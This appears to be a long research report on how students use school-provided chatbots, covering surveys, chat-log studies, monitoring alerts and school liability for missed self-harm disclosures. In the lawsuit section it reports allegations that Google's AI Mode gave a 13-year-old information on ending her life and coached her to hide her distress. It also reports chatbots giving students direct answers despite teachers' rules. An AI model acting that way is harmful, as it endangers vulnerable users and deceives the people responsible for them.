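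The adjusted figure doesn't measure harm either, because all the answers came from one survey at one time and can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. The adjustment could even hide some harm. If talking to a chatbot makes a student lonelier, and the loneliness makes her depressed, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the chatbot's effect on depression.

In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of children who use AI daily said they feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media offers two possible explanations. Lonely children may look for support from AI, and reliance on AI may displace healthier ways of coping.

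Studies that follow the same young people over time could separate the two, but there are very few. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the view that unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots, but it is only one study. A researcher interviewed by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) about the work of Maheux and colleagues said the question still needs long-term research that combines records of behaviour with young people's own accounts.

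The overlap may matter more to a school than the order of events. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the Ontario analysis, suggests that emotional use may be a sign that a young person needs more human support, and her colleague Tracy Vaillancourt sees it as a good opening for a conversation. But only 11% of teachers in CDT's survey had received training on what to do if they suspect that using AI is harming a student's well-being.

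Emotional use of AI would also be an unreliable way to identify students in trouble. Based on the Ontario percentages, about 4,900 students had serious emotional problems and used AI for emotional support, while about 9,200 had such problems but did not use AI this way. A school that looked for distress only in chatbot conversations would miss about two-thirds of the students with serious emotional problems, even if it could read every conversation.

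### How much of it comes from schools

The best available figure suggests that at most about 31% of American high school students who have personal conversations with AI have had them on something their school supplied, such as a laptop or chatbot. The share for school-provided chatbots alone is probably a good deal lower, and nobody has measured it for emotional conversations in particular. The figure also counts students rather than conversations, so it would include someone who once asked a personal question on a school laptop but talks to ChatGPT on a phone every night.

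There is no good evidence on whether adopting a school chatbot makes students confide in AI more, because none of these surveys compared similar students with and without one. A district still has reason to prepare for emotional use of any chatbot it hands out, since between an eighth and a third of young people say they already use AI this way.

Removing the school's chatbot would not necessarily end students' emotional and personal use of AI. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% told Common Sense Media that they had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device. These answers were about schoolwork, but a student with something private to say has even more reason to use a phone.

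Researchers could fill much of the gap with little extra work by asking students, "The last time you talked to a chatbot about your feelings or a personal problem, did you use an account from your school or your own account?" They could ask separately who owned the device. Both questions would need to cover only the student's own use, not that of friends. Researchers would also need to ask each school which chatbots it provides, since students may not know.

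That would show where the conversations take place, but not whether the school's chatbot led to them. To find out, a district could give a new chatbot to half its schools a year before the others and ask students in both groups the same questions before and after. Los Angeles's block on student use could have served as a similar test in reverse, provided someone surveyed students before it began.

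## What logs of school chatbots show about off-task use

Chat logs record what students typed, so they avoid the problems of memory and candour that affect surveys. Researchers have published few studies of children's logs, and those found mostly schoolwork, along with a fair amount of asking for answers and drifting off the subject. The evidence on personal and harmful conversations is much weaker, mainly because nobody sorted the messages in a way that would reliably find such conversations.

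### The national pilot in Liechtenstein

*Thematic and Task-Based Categorization of K-12 GenAI Usages with Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (Schneider, Hasler and colleagues, 2025) analyses ChatGPT conversations from a nationwide pilot between August 2024 and June 2025. The paper describes the country only as small and German-speaking, but it appears to be Liechtenstein, because one of the researchers works for Liechtenstein's school authority and the common words in the chats include Vaduz, the capital. Students and teachers used the model through separate software with virtual classrooms. The logs contain 17,294 messages in 1,339 conversations. They label each message only as coming from a user or from the AI, so it is unknown how many of the conversations were teachers'.

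The researchers sorted the logs by topic and by what people wanted the chatbot to do. For the topics, they took the 400 most common capitalised words (German capitalises its nouns) and had OpenAI's models group them into themes such as nature, family and health. For the tasks, they used only the first message of each conversation. They removed duplicates, which left 1,014 conversations, and cut each message to its first 100 characters. The models then grouped these into eight kinds of task, including creative writing, grammar help, factual questions and emotional support.

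The paper gives examples for each category but no percentages, so readers cannot tell what share of the conversations was schoolwork, play or personal. It has no category for harmful conversations. Schneider and colleagues describe minors' use of the chatbot for sensitive personal topics as "substantial", but their examples give this little support. The family theme includes a request for a Christmas story with gingerbread and an elf. In a health example, a user asks "Dr. Skin" for ten facts about acne, which reads like a class exercise. The emotional support category consists largely of compliments, including some for "new colleagues in education" that were presumably requested by a teacher. Counting nouns also cannot show whether a girl is upset about her father or writing a story about one.

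Students used the chatbot almost entirely during school hours, according to the paper, although it does not explain how the researchers distinguished students' use from teachers' use. The logs therefore come mainly from lessons, when a student usually has a set task, a teacher in the room and classmates who can see the screen. They would hardly ever include the late-night conversations that worry parents most.

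### Classes where the teacher wrote the instructions

*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly measured off-task use in a pilot with 16 teachers in Washington State who used Colleague AI in spring 2025. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Colleague AI, so the figures come partly from the vendor. The pilot produced 1,479 conversations and 36,162 messages from 878 middle and high school students. For each activity, the teacher wrote hidden instructions for the chatbot and an opening message for the class, and could read the chats as they happened.

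The language model GPT-4.1-mini then assessed how closely each conversation kept to the teacher's task. It rated 71.0% fully on track, 28.3% partly on track and 0.5% (about seven conversations) off track. The remaining 0.2% were unclear.

The 0.5% figure understates off-task use, because a conversation that mixed chatter with real work counted as partly on track. Off-topic exchanges appeared in 13.1% of all conversations. Students looked for shortcuts or answers in 15.1%, and 6.9% contained text that seemed to be copied directly from an assignment or another document. A teacher using a similar product could expect about one conversation in eight to go off topic at some point, usually with substantial work on the task as well. The share of conversations fully on track varied by class, from 53.3% in career and technical education to 79.5% with one computer science teacher.

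The chatbot gave away fewer answers when teachers told it not to. Colleague AI's hidden instructions already discouraged direct answers, but the chatbot still gave final answers in 16.2% of conversations where the teacher had not repeated the rule. The rate was 7.7% where the teacher had written "no direct answers" or something similar. The chatbot gave answers more often when students asked for them outright, in 26.1% of conversations compared with 12.5% when they did not.

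Instructions that told students when they had finished also seemed to help. The researchers rated the thinking in each conversation on a four-level scale, from recalling facts to extended reasoning, and compared it with the level the teacher had aimed for. About 38% of conversations fell below that level. The gap was 0.22 levels smaller when the instructions gave a clear end point. These are correlations, and teachers who write careful instructions may also run their lessons more carefully.

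The pilot can't show that the instructions kept students on the subject, because it had no comparison classes that used the chatbot without those instructions. The teacher's presence, the short activities or the novelty of the product could also explain the low off-track rate. Students could also choose an equivalent task without AI, so some of the least willing may not have taken part.

### What restriction changes

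*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) compared an unrestricted AI assistant with several tools that instructors had designed to teach through hints and questions. Everyone in the study was at university, so it is only indirect evidence about children. It also measured whether students used the tools to learn or to extract answers, which is different from whether they stayed on the subject.

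Students in the course with the unrestricted assistant often pasted assignment questions word for word. The restricted tools were optional, and students mostly used them under pressure, with 59% of a semester's interactions coming in a single exam week. Stricter rules lengthened conversations. In one biochemistry course, conversations averaged 9.0 messages with a tutor that gave answers when pressed and 14.5 with one that withheld them until students showed some understanding. The longer conversations could reflect more thinking or just more attempts to get around the tutor's rules.

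Kobler and colleagues found that students' behaviour was more strongly associated with how a course used AI than with how the tool was designed. This suggests that schools will achieve less by buying a restricted chatbot than by deciding when and why students should use it. But the courses also differed in subject and many other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of restriction.

The Sydney study also gives a reason for caution about Liu and colleagues' results. It compared GPT-4.1-mini, the model they used, with human judges. When the model rated one message at a time for whether a student was exploring or seeking answers, it matched the human score exactly 66% of the time. When it rated whole conversations, as Liu and colleagues had it do, the match fell to 16%. Judging whether a student kept to a task is probably easier, and a human who checked 50 of their conversations agreed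 with the model on 87% of the most important ratings. But if 0.5% of conversations are off track, a random sample of 50 has about a 78% chance of including none, so a check of that size is weak evidence of how accurately the model rates the rarest and most worrying category.

### South Australia's official count

South Australia's education department has published a much larger count. It built a chatbot called EdChat with Microsoft and tried it in 16 schools. The appendix to its usage review, *EdChat* (2024), covers 9,766 students between July 2023 and June 2024. An analytics company used a language model to summarise each conversation and assign it to a school subject. Of about 90,500 student conversations, 23% were about English and 20% about science. Only 6.4% fitted no subject, and the department has since publicised the other 94% as related to the curriculum.

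The appendix calls these statistics "indicative only", and it defines the subjects broadly. The keywords for health and physical education include mental health, drugs and alcohol, sexual health and personal safety, so a student who told EdChat that she was depressed could count as doing health coursework. This subject had 5,948 conversations, slightly more than the 5,788 that fitted no subject. If all the health conversations were personal, the share unrelated to schoolwork would roughly double to 13%. The real figure must be lower, since schools teach health, but the published table can't show how much lower. The analysis also left out requests for images, which are an obvious way to play with a chatbot.

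Unlike the Liechtenstein logs, EdChat's data include use outside lessons. Martin Westwell, chief executive of the South Australian Department for Education, wrote that students kept using it in the evenings and on weekends. The department's web page *EdChat* states that nobody monitors chats in real time. Even so, students do not seem to have gone off task much more outside school hours. The department's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025) reports that 93% of prompts in school hours concerned curriculum subjects, almost the same as the share of conversations across all hours. The comparison is rough because prompts and conversations are different units, and both figures depend on the same generous definitions.

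### Vendor figures on blocked and flagged chats

The largest dataset comes from Securly, a company that sells web filters and safety alerts to American schools and that collected and sorted the data itself. *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covered December 2025 to February 2026. An update, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), extended the period to 17 April and included 193,603 students in 1,454 districts. The data cover chatbots used on school-issued devices, so they may include students' own ChatGPT accounts as well as chatbots that schools supplied.

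In the longer period, the system blocked or redirected at least one prompt for breaking district policy (a "deflection") in 22% of conversations. In nearly 93% of these conversations, students tried to get the chatbot to do their schoolwork. Games made up 4.2% and sexual content 1.0%, with smaller shares for firearms, hate, drugs and gambling. Deflections for anything other than schoolwork occurred in about 1.6% of all 2.25 million conversations.

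That 1.6% does not measure off-task use, because off-task conversations can fall within the other 78%, which Securly calls "educationally appropriate". The label means only that a conversation broke no district rule, so an hour spent discussing a break-up would count as appropriate unless the district had restricted the subject. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, quotes Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise, who wanted to know what students had asked in the conversations that passed.

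Securly also sells an alert product that scans for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. It flagged 47,429 prompts over the 138 days. The last column below shows the number of flags per conversation on each platform.

| Platform | Conversations | Flagged prompts | Flags per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 838,344 | 35,934 | 43 |
| Gemini | 872,054 | 10,227 | 12 |
| Securly AI Chat | 436,975 | 848 | 2 |
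| Other tools, including MagicSchool and Copilot | 105,103 | 420 | 4 |

The differences are large, and students may well take private or alarming matters to ChatGPT rather than to a chatbot with the school's name on it. But the flags came only from districts that use the alert product, while the conversations came from all districts. If ChatGPT is more common in districts with alerts, its rate will look too high. One conversation can also produce several flags. Securly also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the chatbot with the lowest rate.

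Securly's overall figure of about 2% has the same problems, and it combines bullying and violence with self-harm. Klein reports that the company flagged only 0.4% of students' web searches. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, said it was too early to explain the gap, but that the company had spent years refining its system for searches, while its work on AI chats was new. More false alarms in chats could explain part of the difference. Securly has not published how many flags turned out to be real.

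One student asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Software that sorts conversations by task, as in Liechtenstein, could easily have classified this request as help with writing.

Some schools also provide chatbots specifically for students' well-being. *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (Coffey, 2025) reports figures from Alongside, a company that sells such a chatbot, based on more than 250,000 messages from students in 19 states. The company classed 2% of conversations as high risk, and about 38% of the students in them said they had thought about suicide. If each of those students had one such conversation, they would account for roughly 1 in 130 of all conversations. In many cases the school had not known. This chatbot is meant for personal conversation, so its figures can't be applied to a maths tutor, but they show that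 some students will tell school software things they have not told the adults there.

### Rare disclosures and small samples

A district might read the Liechtenstein study, find no mention of self-harm, and conclude that students don't raise it with school chatbots. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Suppose that 1 conversation in 2,000 contains a disclosure of self-harm. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, since nobody has measured it for an ordinary school chatbot. The chance that a given conversation contains no disclosure is 1,999/2,000, or 0.9995. If conversations are independent, the chance that none of 1,339 contains one is

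0.9995^1,339 ≈ 0.51.

The sample would therefore have about a 51% chance of containing no disclosures. The American pilot was only slightly larger, with 1,479 conversations, and would have a 48% chance of containing none. At the same rate, a district whose students have a million conversations a year should expect about 500 disclosures.

The calculation somewhat understates the chance of finding no disclosures. If a quarter of the Liechtenstein conversations were teachers', only about 1,000 would be students', and that chance would rise to about 61%. Disclosures also cluster, because a student in difficulty may return to the subject several times. For a given overall rate, clustering makes a small sample more likely to contain none.

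Researchers would need about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one disclosure at this rate, and far more to estimate how common disclosures are. They would also have to recognise the disclosures. Schneider and colleagues sorted tasks by the first 100 characters of a conversation, so a student who began with a fractions problem and later mentioned hurting herself would have been counted as asking about fractions. Liu and colleagues' checklist included off-topic exchanges and attempts to get around the rules, but not distress. South Australia's sample was large enough to contain about 45 disclosures at the assumed rate, but its analysts were looking for school subjects.

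All these logs are harder to interpret because students know they are being watched. Some may avoid mentioning their home life because a teacher can read the chat, while others may mention it for the same reason. Logs from a closely supervised pilot are therefore a poor guide to what students will type once they have the same chatbot every evening.

### What schools and vendors could publish

Vendors and education departments already hold enough data to answer most of these questions, but they publish mostly about teachers. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu et al., 2026) covers 412,304 messages between Colleague AI and 2,891 teachers in 12 unnamed districts. The platform had 77,486 students on its class lists and offered an AI tutor, but the report, which the vendor co-wrote, does not cover students' messages. Stanford SCALE's *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* examined more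 than 15,000 chat threads from SchoolAI, another classroom product, all started by teachers.

The main objection to publishing more is privacy. Schneider and colleagues decided not to release even their anonymised conversations, because new techniques might identify the children who wrote them. That is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but totals carry much less risk. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) used what it calls a "privacy-preserving analysis" to count learning conversations on ChatGPT across all age groups. A company that can do this could publish similar counts for its school accounts. Small schools would still need to be careful, since reporting one self-harm alert in a year group of 40 could lead people to try to identify the student. The state could combine small schools' figures before publishing them.

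A useful annual report would include the number of student conversations, the share outside school hours and the share unrelated to schoolwork. It would also include how many conversations the system flagged, the reasons for the flags, and how many flags staff judged to be real. Someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to check what the filter missed. Florida's new rule already requires districts to report their use of AI tools to the state, so adding these counts would be a small change.

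Published figures can also mislead. Klein's article begins by reporting that about one in five student interactions involved "cheating, self-harm, bullying, and other problematic behaviors". The figure is accurate, but nearly all of those interactions were students trying to get their schoolwork done for them. A district that detects more distress may also look more dangerous than one that doesn't check for it, which gives administrators a reason not to publish. If every district had to report the same counts in the same way, those that monitor carefully would have less to fear from publishing theirs.

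The appendix to South Australia's review is dated November 2024, but the department didn't publish the review until 15 September 2025, the same day it announced that EdChat would go to all public high schools. Parents could have used the figures in the appendix ten months earlier, while the department was still planning the expansion.

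## When a student tells a school chatbot about self-harm: alerts, duty of care and liability

Students can use many school chatbots at home, so some will type something alarming when nobody at the school is working. Suppose a 15-year-old is answering history questions at 11 p.m. with a tutoring chatbot his district bought, and he types, "I don't see the point of this. I want to die."

An adult can help the student that night only if the chatbot replies safely, a filter flags the message, an alert reaches somebody who is awake, and that person acts.

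### From the message to the adult on call

In a good reply, the chatbot would take him seriously, ask whether he is in danger now, and give him the number of a crisis line (988 in the United States, by call or text). It would urge him to wake a parent and would not promise to keep the conversation secret. Some school products fall short of this. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that its testers rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January 2026, partly because they judged its behaviour on mental health and emotional support unsafe. They also found it treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same.

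The vendor's filter checks the same message. It can easily catch "I want to die", but an indirect hint like "I won't need to hand this in on Friday" is much harder to detect. "This homework makes me want to die" will probably set off a false alarm.

The district may also have separate monitoring software, such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert or GoGuardian, which scans students' school accounts or devices. Gaggle alone covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts, according to Cai's *Beyond the Classroom* (2026). Software that scans only a student's school email and documents would miss a chat on another company's website. Software on the laptop itself may catch more than the chatbot's filter. In Marana, Arizona, Gaggle detected a threat that a student typed at home on a school laptop and deleted within seconds, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Family sues Marana school district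 over never-sent email*. If the 15-year-old deleted his message before sending it, only software on the laptop could detect it.

Some companies have a trained reviewer read the student's message before they alert the school, which removes some false alarms but takes time. The alert then goes to the people the school has listed. If the list contains only a teacher's work email address, an alert sent at night may go unread until morning.

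The person on call has to identify the student, read the rest of the conversation and phone a parent. If no parent answers, she may have to ask the police to visit the house. She needs a working home phone number and has to know whom to call instead if the student has written that he is afraid of his father.

The parents of a 13-year-old girl, whom they call Emma, sued Google in November 2026, alleging that something similar happened in Charlotte, North Carolina, that March. *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, says that she began using AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, heavily on her school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. The lawyers allege that it convinced her she had severe psychological disorders, gave her information about ways to end her life and coached her to hide her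 distress.

The school's monitoring software eventually sent an alert about a document rather than the chats. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a small news site's summary of the complaint, says Emma began a Google document titled "Funeral" on 13 February and the software flagged it on 17 March. The lawyers say the school had set up the software wrongly, so the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and who then warned the parents. Emma's mother, who was away, logged into the school account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note until Emma's father stepped in.

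The New York Times account in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) says instead that the school sent the warning. If the lawyers are right, the alert worked only because a former employee was still willing to act on it. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. A district can check its own system for the same fault by typing a plain statement about suicide into a test account at 11 p.m. and seeing who phones.

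### What alerts have done in real districts

Companies that sell monitoring software rarely publish their error rates, so the best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The software flagged Natasha Torkzaban, then a student, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted students' photography coursework after wrongly detecting nudity.

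Officials did not dismiss the remaining alerts, which number more than 400. They say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended it as a trade "for the greater good". No one can tell from the records how many students in danger the software missed.

In August 2025 nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. They later amended the suit to allege that students cannot opt out (The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*). One plaintiff had asked the district for records about Gaggle and waited weeks for a reply. Gaggle had been blocking the district's emails to her because of words in the records she had requested, according to the Kansas Press Association opinion column *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (2025).

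The district then stopped using Gaggle and gave this as one reason for the judge to dismiss the case. Smith found that it did not mention its move to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring (*School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*). A judge has since ordered the district to answer the students' records requests (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*).

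In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of enrolment, and at the district's arts school the figure was about one in four (*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*). Chele Pierce, a counsellor there, said that an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she may not know. Even a false alarm can have this benefit if a counsellor responds.

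Police sometimes respond to these alerts. In 2025 a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The monitoring software Gaggle alerted the campus police officer, who arrested him. He said he was "just joking", according to Euronews (2025). An adult clearly had to follow up on that message, and the software flagged it quickly, but the same process would send a police officer to a student who had written about killing himself.

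In 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her that morning. Her mother said they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle's product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment".

Polk County, Florida, reported that its school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts about students from Gaggle over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health examination. Some of those students may be alive because of it. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The district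 has not published how the hospitalised students fared afterwards, so its figures don't show whether the hospitalisations did more good than harm.

A Gaggle spokeswoman told Education Week (2021) that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a single year. It based that figure on reports from districts and on flagged messages that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Many people who make a plan do not kill themselves, and others would have got help elsewhere, so the figure is better read as a count of serious alerts. The Future of Privacy Forum thought it unclear whether systems like Gaggle's could accurately identify students at risk.

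### Eighteen true alerts and fifty false ones

Even good software will produce mostly false alarms if few students are in danger. Suppose a district has 10,000 students, and 20 of them are in crisis in a particular month. Its software detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will then produce

- 20 × 0.90 = 18 true alerts;
- 9,980 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false alerts.

Only 18 of the 68 alerts, about 26%, concern a student in crisis, and the software misses two other students who are in crisis. The vendor could truthfully say that the software raises no alert for 99.5% of students who are not in crisis, even though staff would find that nearly three in four alerts are false. Lawrence's figures are slightly better than these, so they do not show that its software was unusually bad.

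The district could make the software stricter. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, there would be only about 10 false alarms a month. But a stricter filter usually misses more real cases. If detection fell to 60%, the district would miss eight of the 20 students.

If the 0.5% applies to each conversation rather than to each student, and 2,000 students each have one conversation with the chatbot every day, the district will get 10 false alerts a day, or 300 a month. A district comparing products should therefore ask vendors for the number of false alerts per 1,000 students per month, so it can estimate how many staff it needs to handle them.

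Gary Margolis, who ran the monitoring company Social Sentinel, argued that the benefit of what such systems catch far outweighs any harm from false positives (Education Week (2019)). His argument is persuasive when a false alarm leads to a five-minute talk with a counsellor, but much less so when the student spends a night in a cell. False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones, because a counsellor who has dealt with 50 false alarms may be slower to open the next alert.

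### Whether a school has to monitor

Vendors sometimes tell schools that the law requires monitoring. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed made this claim to Teen Vogue in *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges*, citing the Children's Internet Protection Act. The Act, which Congress passed in 2000, requires schools that take certain federal money or discounts for internet access to filter obscene and harmful images and to have a safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online.

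Bennett's claim is only partly true. The Act also states that it does not require schools to track the internet use of identifiable people. A teacher walking around a computer room probably counts as monitoring, and the Act does not mention reading chats, detecting suicidal thoughts or staffing an alert line at night. England's safeguarding guidance says more explicitly that schools should have filtering and monitoring systems.

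A district may voluntarily take on a wider duty. American courts generally hold that anyone who undertakes to protect others must do so with reasonable care, especially if people rely on that protection. If a district tells parents that its chatbot alerts staff to signs of self-harm, parents may watch their children's use less closely. The district would then find it harder to argue that it had no duty to respond to the alerts.

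### Negligence, step by step

Suppose the vendor's filter flags the boy's message and emails a school counsellor at 11:02 p.m. At 2 a.m. the boy tries to kill himself, and he survives with lasting injuries. The counsellor reads the email at 7:40 that morning. If his parents sue the district, they must prove that it owed him a duty, that it breached that duty, that he suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm.

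The leading case on duty of care is the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old at a Maryland middle school, told friends that she intended to kill herself. According to her father's lawsuit, the friends told a counsellor, who told Nicole's own counsellor. The two counsellors asked Nicole about it, she denied it, and they did not tell her parents or the school's administrators. Nicole died soon afterwards in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl.

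The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are "on notice" of a student's suicidal intent. No court had found such a duty before, according to Education Week. Nicole's denial did not end the duty as a matter of law, because teenagers are more likely to confide in friends than in adults. The counsellors argued that students need confidentiality, but the school's policy did not allow it where suicide was concerned. The judges also thought the duty was a small burden, since a phone call to Nicole's father would have been enough.

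Nicole died on a school holiday in a public park, some distance from her school. The claim could still go ahead because it concerned what the counsellors failed to tell her father, who could have kept her safe at home. The district therefore can't defeat the boy's claim just by showing that he was in his bedroom at night. Its better argument is that no employee knew about the message until 7:40. *Eisel* binds only Maryland courts, and two of the seven judges agreed with the result but worried that the majority had described the duty too broadly.

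To prove **breach**, the parents must show that a reasonable district would have done more. The clearest breaches occur when an employee knows a student is at risk and stays silent. In 1989, in Polk County, which later used Gaggle, a student told an assistant principal that he had found 13-year-old Shawn Wyke trying to hang himself in a school restroom. The administrator did not tell Shawn's mother, and Shawn killed himself the next day. Education Week (2000) reports that a federal court found the school board negligent and awarded her $167,000.

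The 11 p.m. case is harder because the counsellor was asleep. The district would say that it bought a homework tool and that no school employs counsellors overnight. The parents would reply that the district chose to leave the tool on at night and send alerts to an inbox that nobody read until morning. The district could have sent night alerts to a crisis service or to the parents, switched the chatbot off at 10 p.m., or warned families that staff read alerts only during working hours. These measures are inexpensive, so a district that had considered none of them would have a weak defence.

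A district could not easily defend itself on the grounds that most alerts are false. The court in *Eisel* thought that even a relatively remote possibility of suicide might create a duty, because the harm is so great. In the invented district above, each alert has about a one in four chance of being real.

Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost advises districts to consider protocols for responding to threats that students type into AI software. A written protocol helps the district if staff follow it, but gives parents useful evidence against the district if they don't.

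**Causation.** The parents must show that a prompt response would probably have prevented the injury. Their case is good because three hours passed between the alert and the attempt, and the parents were asleep in the same house. If the student had made the attempt at 11:10, even a well-run system might have been too slow. The Montgomery County defendants argued that suicide is a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. The Maryland court refused to apply that rule automatically to adolescents and left causation for trial.

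His injuries clearly count as damage. If his father had woken and stopped him, the family could still have suffered badly, but many courts are cautious about claims for emotional harm alone.

### Whether an unread transcript gives the school notice

If the filter misses the message, the transcript may go unread, even though the vendor stores it and any teacher in the boy's course could open it. Because the duty in *Eisel* depended on notice, the parents would then have to argue that the district should be treated as knowing what was in its own records.

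They could point out that the law sometimes treats people as knowing what a reasonable inspection would have shown them. A shop can be liable for a spill left on the floor for hours, even if no employee saw it. The district picked a tool that keeps transcripts, and it may have told students that teachers can see their activity. A student who reads that notice might even write the message hoping a teacher will see it.

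The parents could also point to FERPA's school official exception. If the district treats the vendor as part of the school under FERPA, it would be awkward for it to call the vendor an outsider when a child writes about suicide. Courts often attribute to an organisation what its agents learn in the course of their work, although a vendor's server does not learn anything in the ordinary sense by storing a message.

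The district would reply that the Maryland court relied on direct evidence that people had told the counsellors the student was suicidal. The court contrasted this with *Bogust v. Iverson*, a Wisconsin case in which a college counsellor was not liable because nothing showed that anyone had told him this about his student. Reading every chat by 10,000 students would also be a very large burden, unlike making a phone call. Schools have stored students' emails and essays for years without anyone expecting staff to read them all.

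A rule that storage amounts to notice could also lead districts to delete transcripts as fast as the law allows, which would leave parents with nothing to read, or to scan everything students write. The Lawrence students are suing over that kind of scanning.

The district has the better argument if nobody read the transcript. That should change once software has flagged the message, because the system has then picked out one student from thousands and somebody only has to look. An alert sent to a former employee, or to an inbox nobody checks, should still count as notice to the district, because the district chose who receives the alerts. In cases between these two, a court would probably focus more on whether someone was careless than on what the district "knew". Examples are a teacher who opened the transcript to mark the history answers and missed the last line, or a district that switched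 off the vendor's alerts to save staff time.

A school may not have the transcript. Emma's lawyers allege that Google gives ordinary account holders complete records of their AI conversations but suppresses those records for student accounts, so neither schools nor parents can see them. A district could hardly be on notice of chats that its supplier hid from it, although it could be criticised for accepting such a product.

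### Government immunity

A family that proves negligence may recover little from a public school. Governments are immune from many lawsuits unless they have agreed to be sued, and each state sets its own terms. Under the Maryland statutes in force when the court decided *Eisel*, a county school board could claim immunity for any amount above its insurance limit, or above $100,000 if it insured itself. Employees who acted within the scope of their job, without malice or gross negligence, were not personally liable.

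Many states also distinguish between discretionary acts, which call for judgement, and ministerial acts, which follow a fixed instruction. They usually protect employees from liability only for discretionary acts. Deciding whether a student's remark is serious looks discretionary, and the American School Counselor Association's *Suicide and Child Abuse Reporting* acknowledges that courts might not treat telling parents about suicidal thoughts as a ministerial duty. The association holds counsellors to a stricter ethical standard, under which calling the parents is an "absolute duty" even when suicide is only a remote possibility.

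This gives districts an unfortunate incentive to keep their protocols vague. A protocol that requires staff to phone a parent within 15 minutes of an alert would protect students better than an instruction to use good judgement. But it may also turn the call into a ministerial act, so that an employee who fails to make it loses immunity. A district's lawyer and its counsellors could easily give opposite advice on how to word the protocol.

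### Duties a school cannot pass to a contractor

A district may be liable for a missed message even if a vendor ran the chatbot and the filter. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) gives the fullest account of when a school is responsible for a contractor's negligence. A ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury at a swimming lesson held in school hours, where the swimming teacher and lifeguard worked for a contractor. The court held that the education authority could be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, even if the authority itself had done nothing wrong.

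Normally an organisation is not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Lord Sumption described an exception, called a non-delegable duty, which has five features:

1. The injured person is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent.
2. An existing relationship puts that person in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
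3. The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has handed a contractor an integral part of the duty, along with the care and control of the person that go with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very function.

A 15-year-old using a school chatbot easily meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful at 11 p.m., when his parents are looking after him. Lord Sumption said the duty generally applies in school hours and on school premises, but also at other times and places where a school carries out its educational functions. If a teacher had set the history questions as homework on the chatbot, the family could argue that the school was carrying out those functions that night. Their argument would be much weaker if he had opened the chatbot out of curiosity.

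The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because a software company, unlike a swimming teacher, never takes charge of a child. Lord Sumption excluded bus drivers, theatres and zoos because schools give them no control over pupils. The family would have the strongest case if the school had hired the vendor to watch for signs of self-harm. Supervision is part of a school's own job, and a filter that missed a plain statement about self-harm would have failed at the task the school delegated.

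Lord Sumption's reasons apply fairly well to chatbots. The law requires parents to entrust their children to a school, and they generally know nothing about its contractors and have no influence over them. Only the school can check whether a contractor is competent. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it decided only that the girl's claim could go to trial. But even without a non-delegable duty, a school remains liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor, and the failed purchase in Los Angeles shows how little checking a district may do.

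### The suits against chatbot companies

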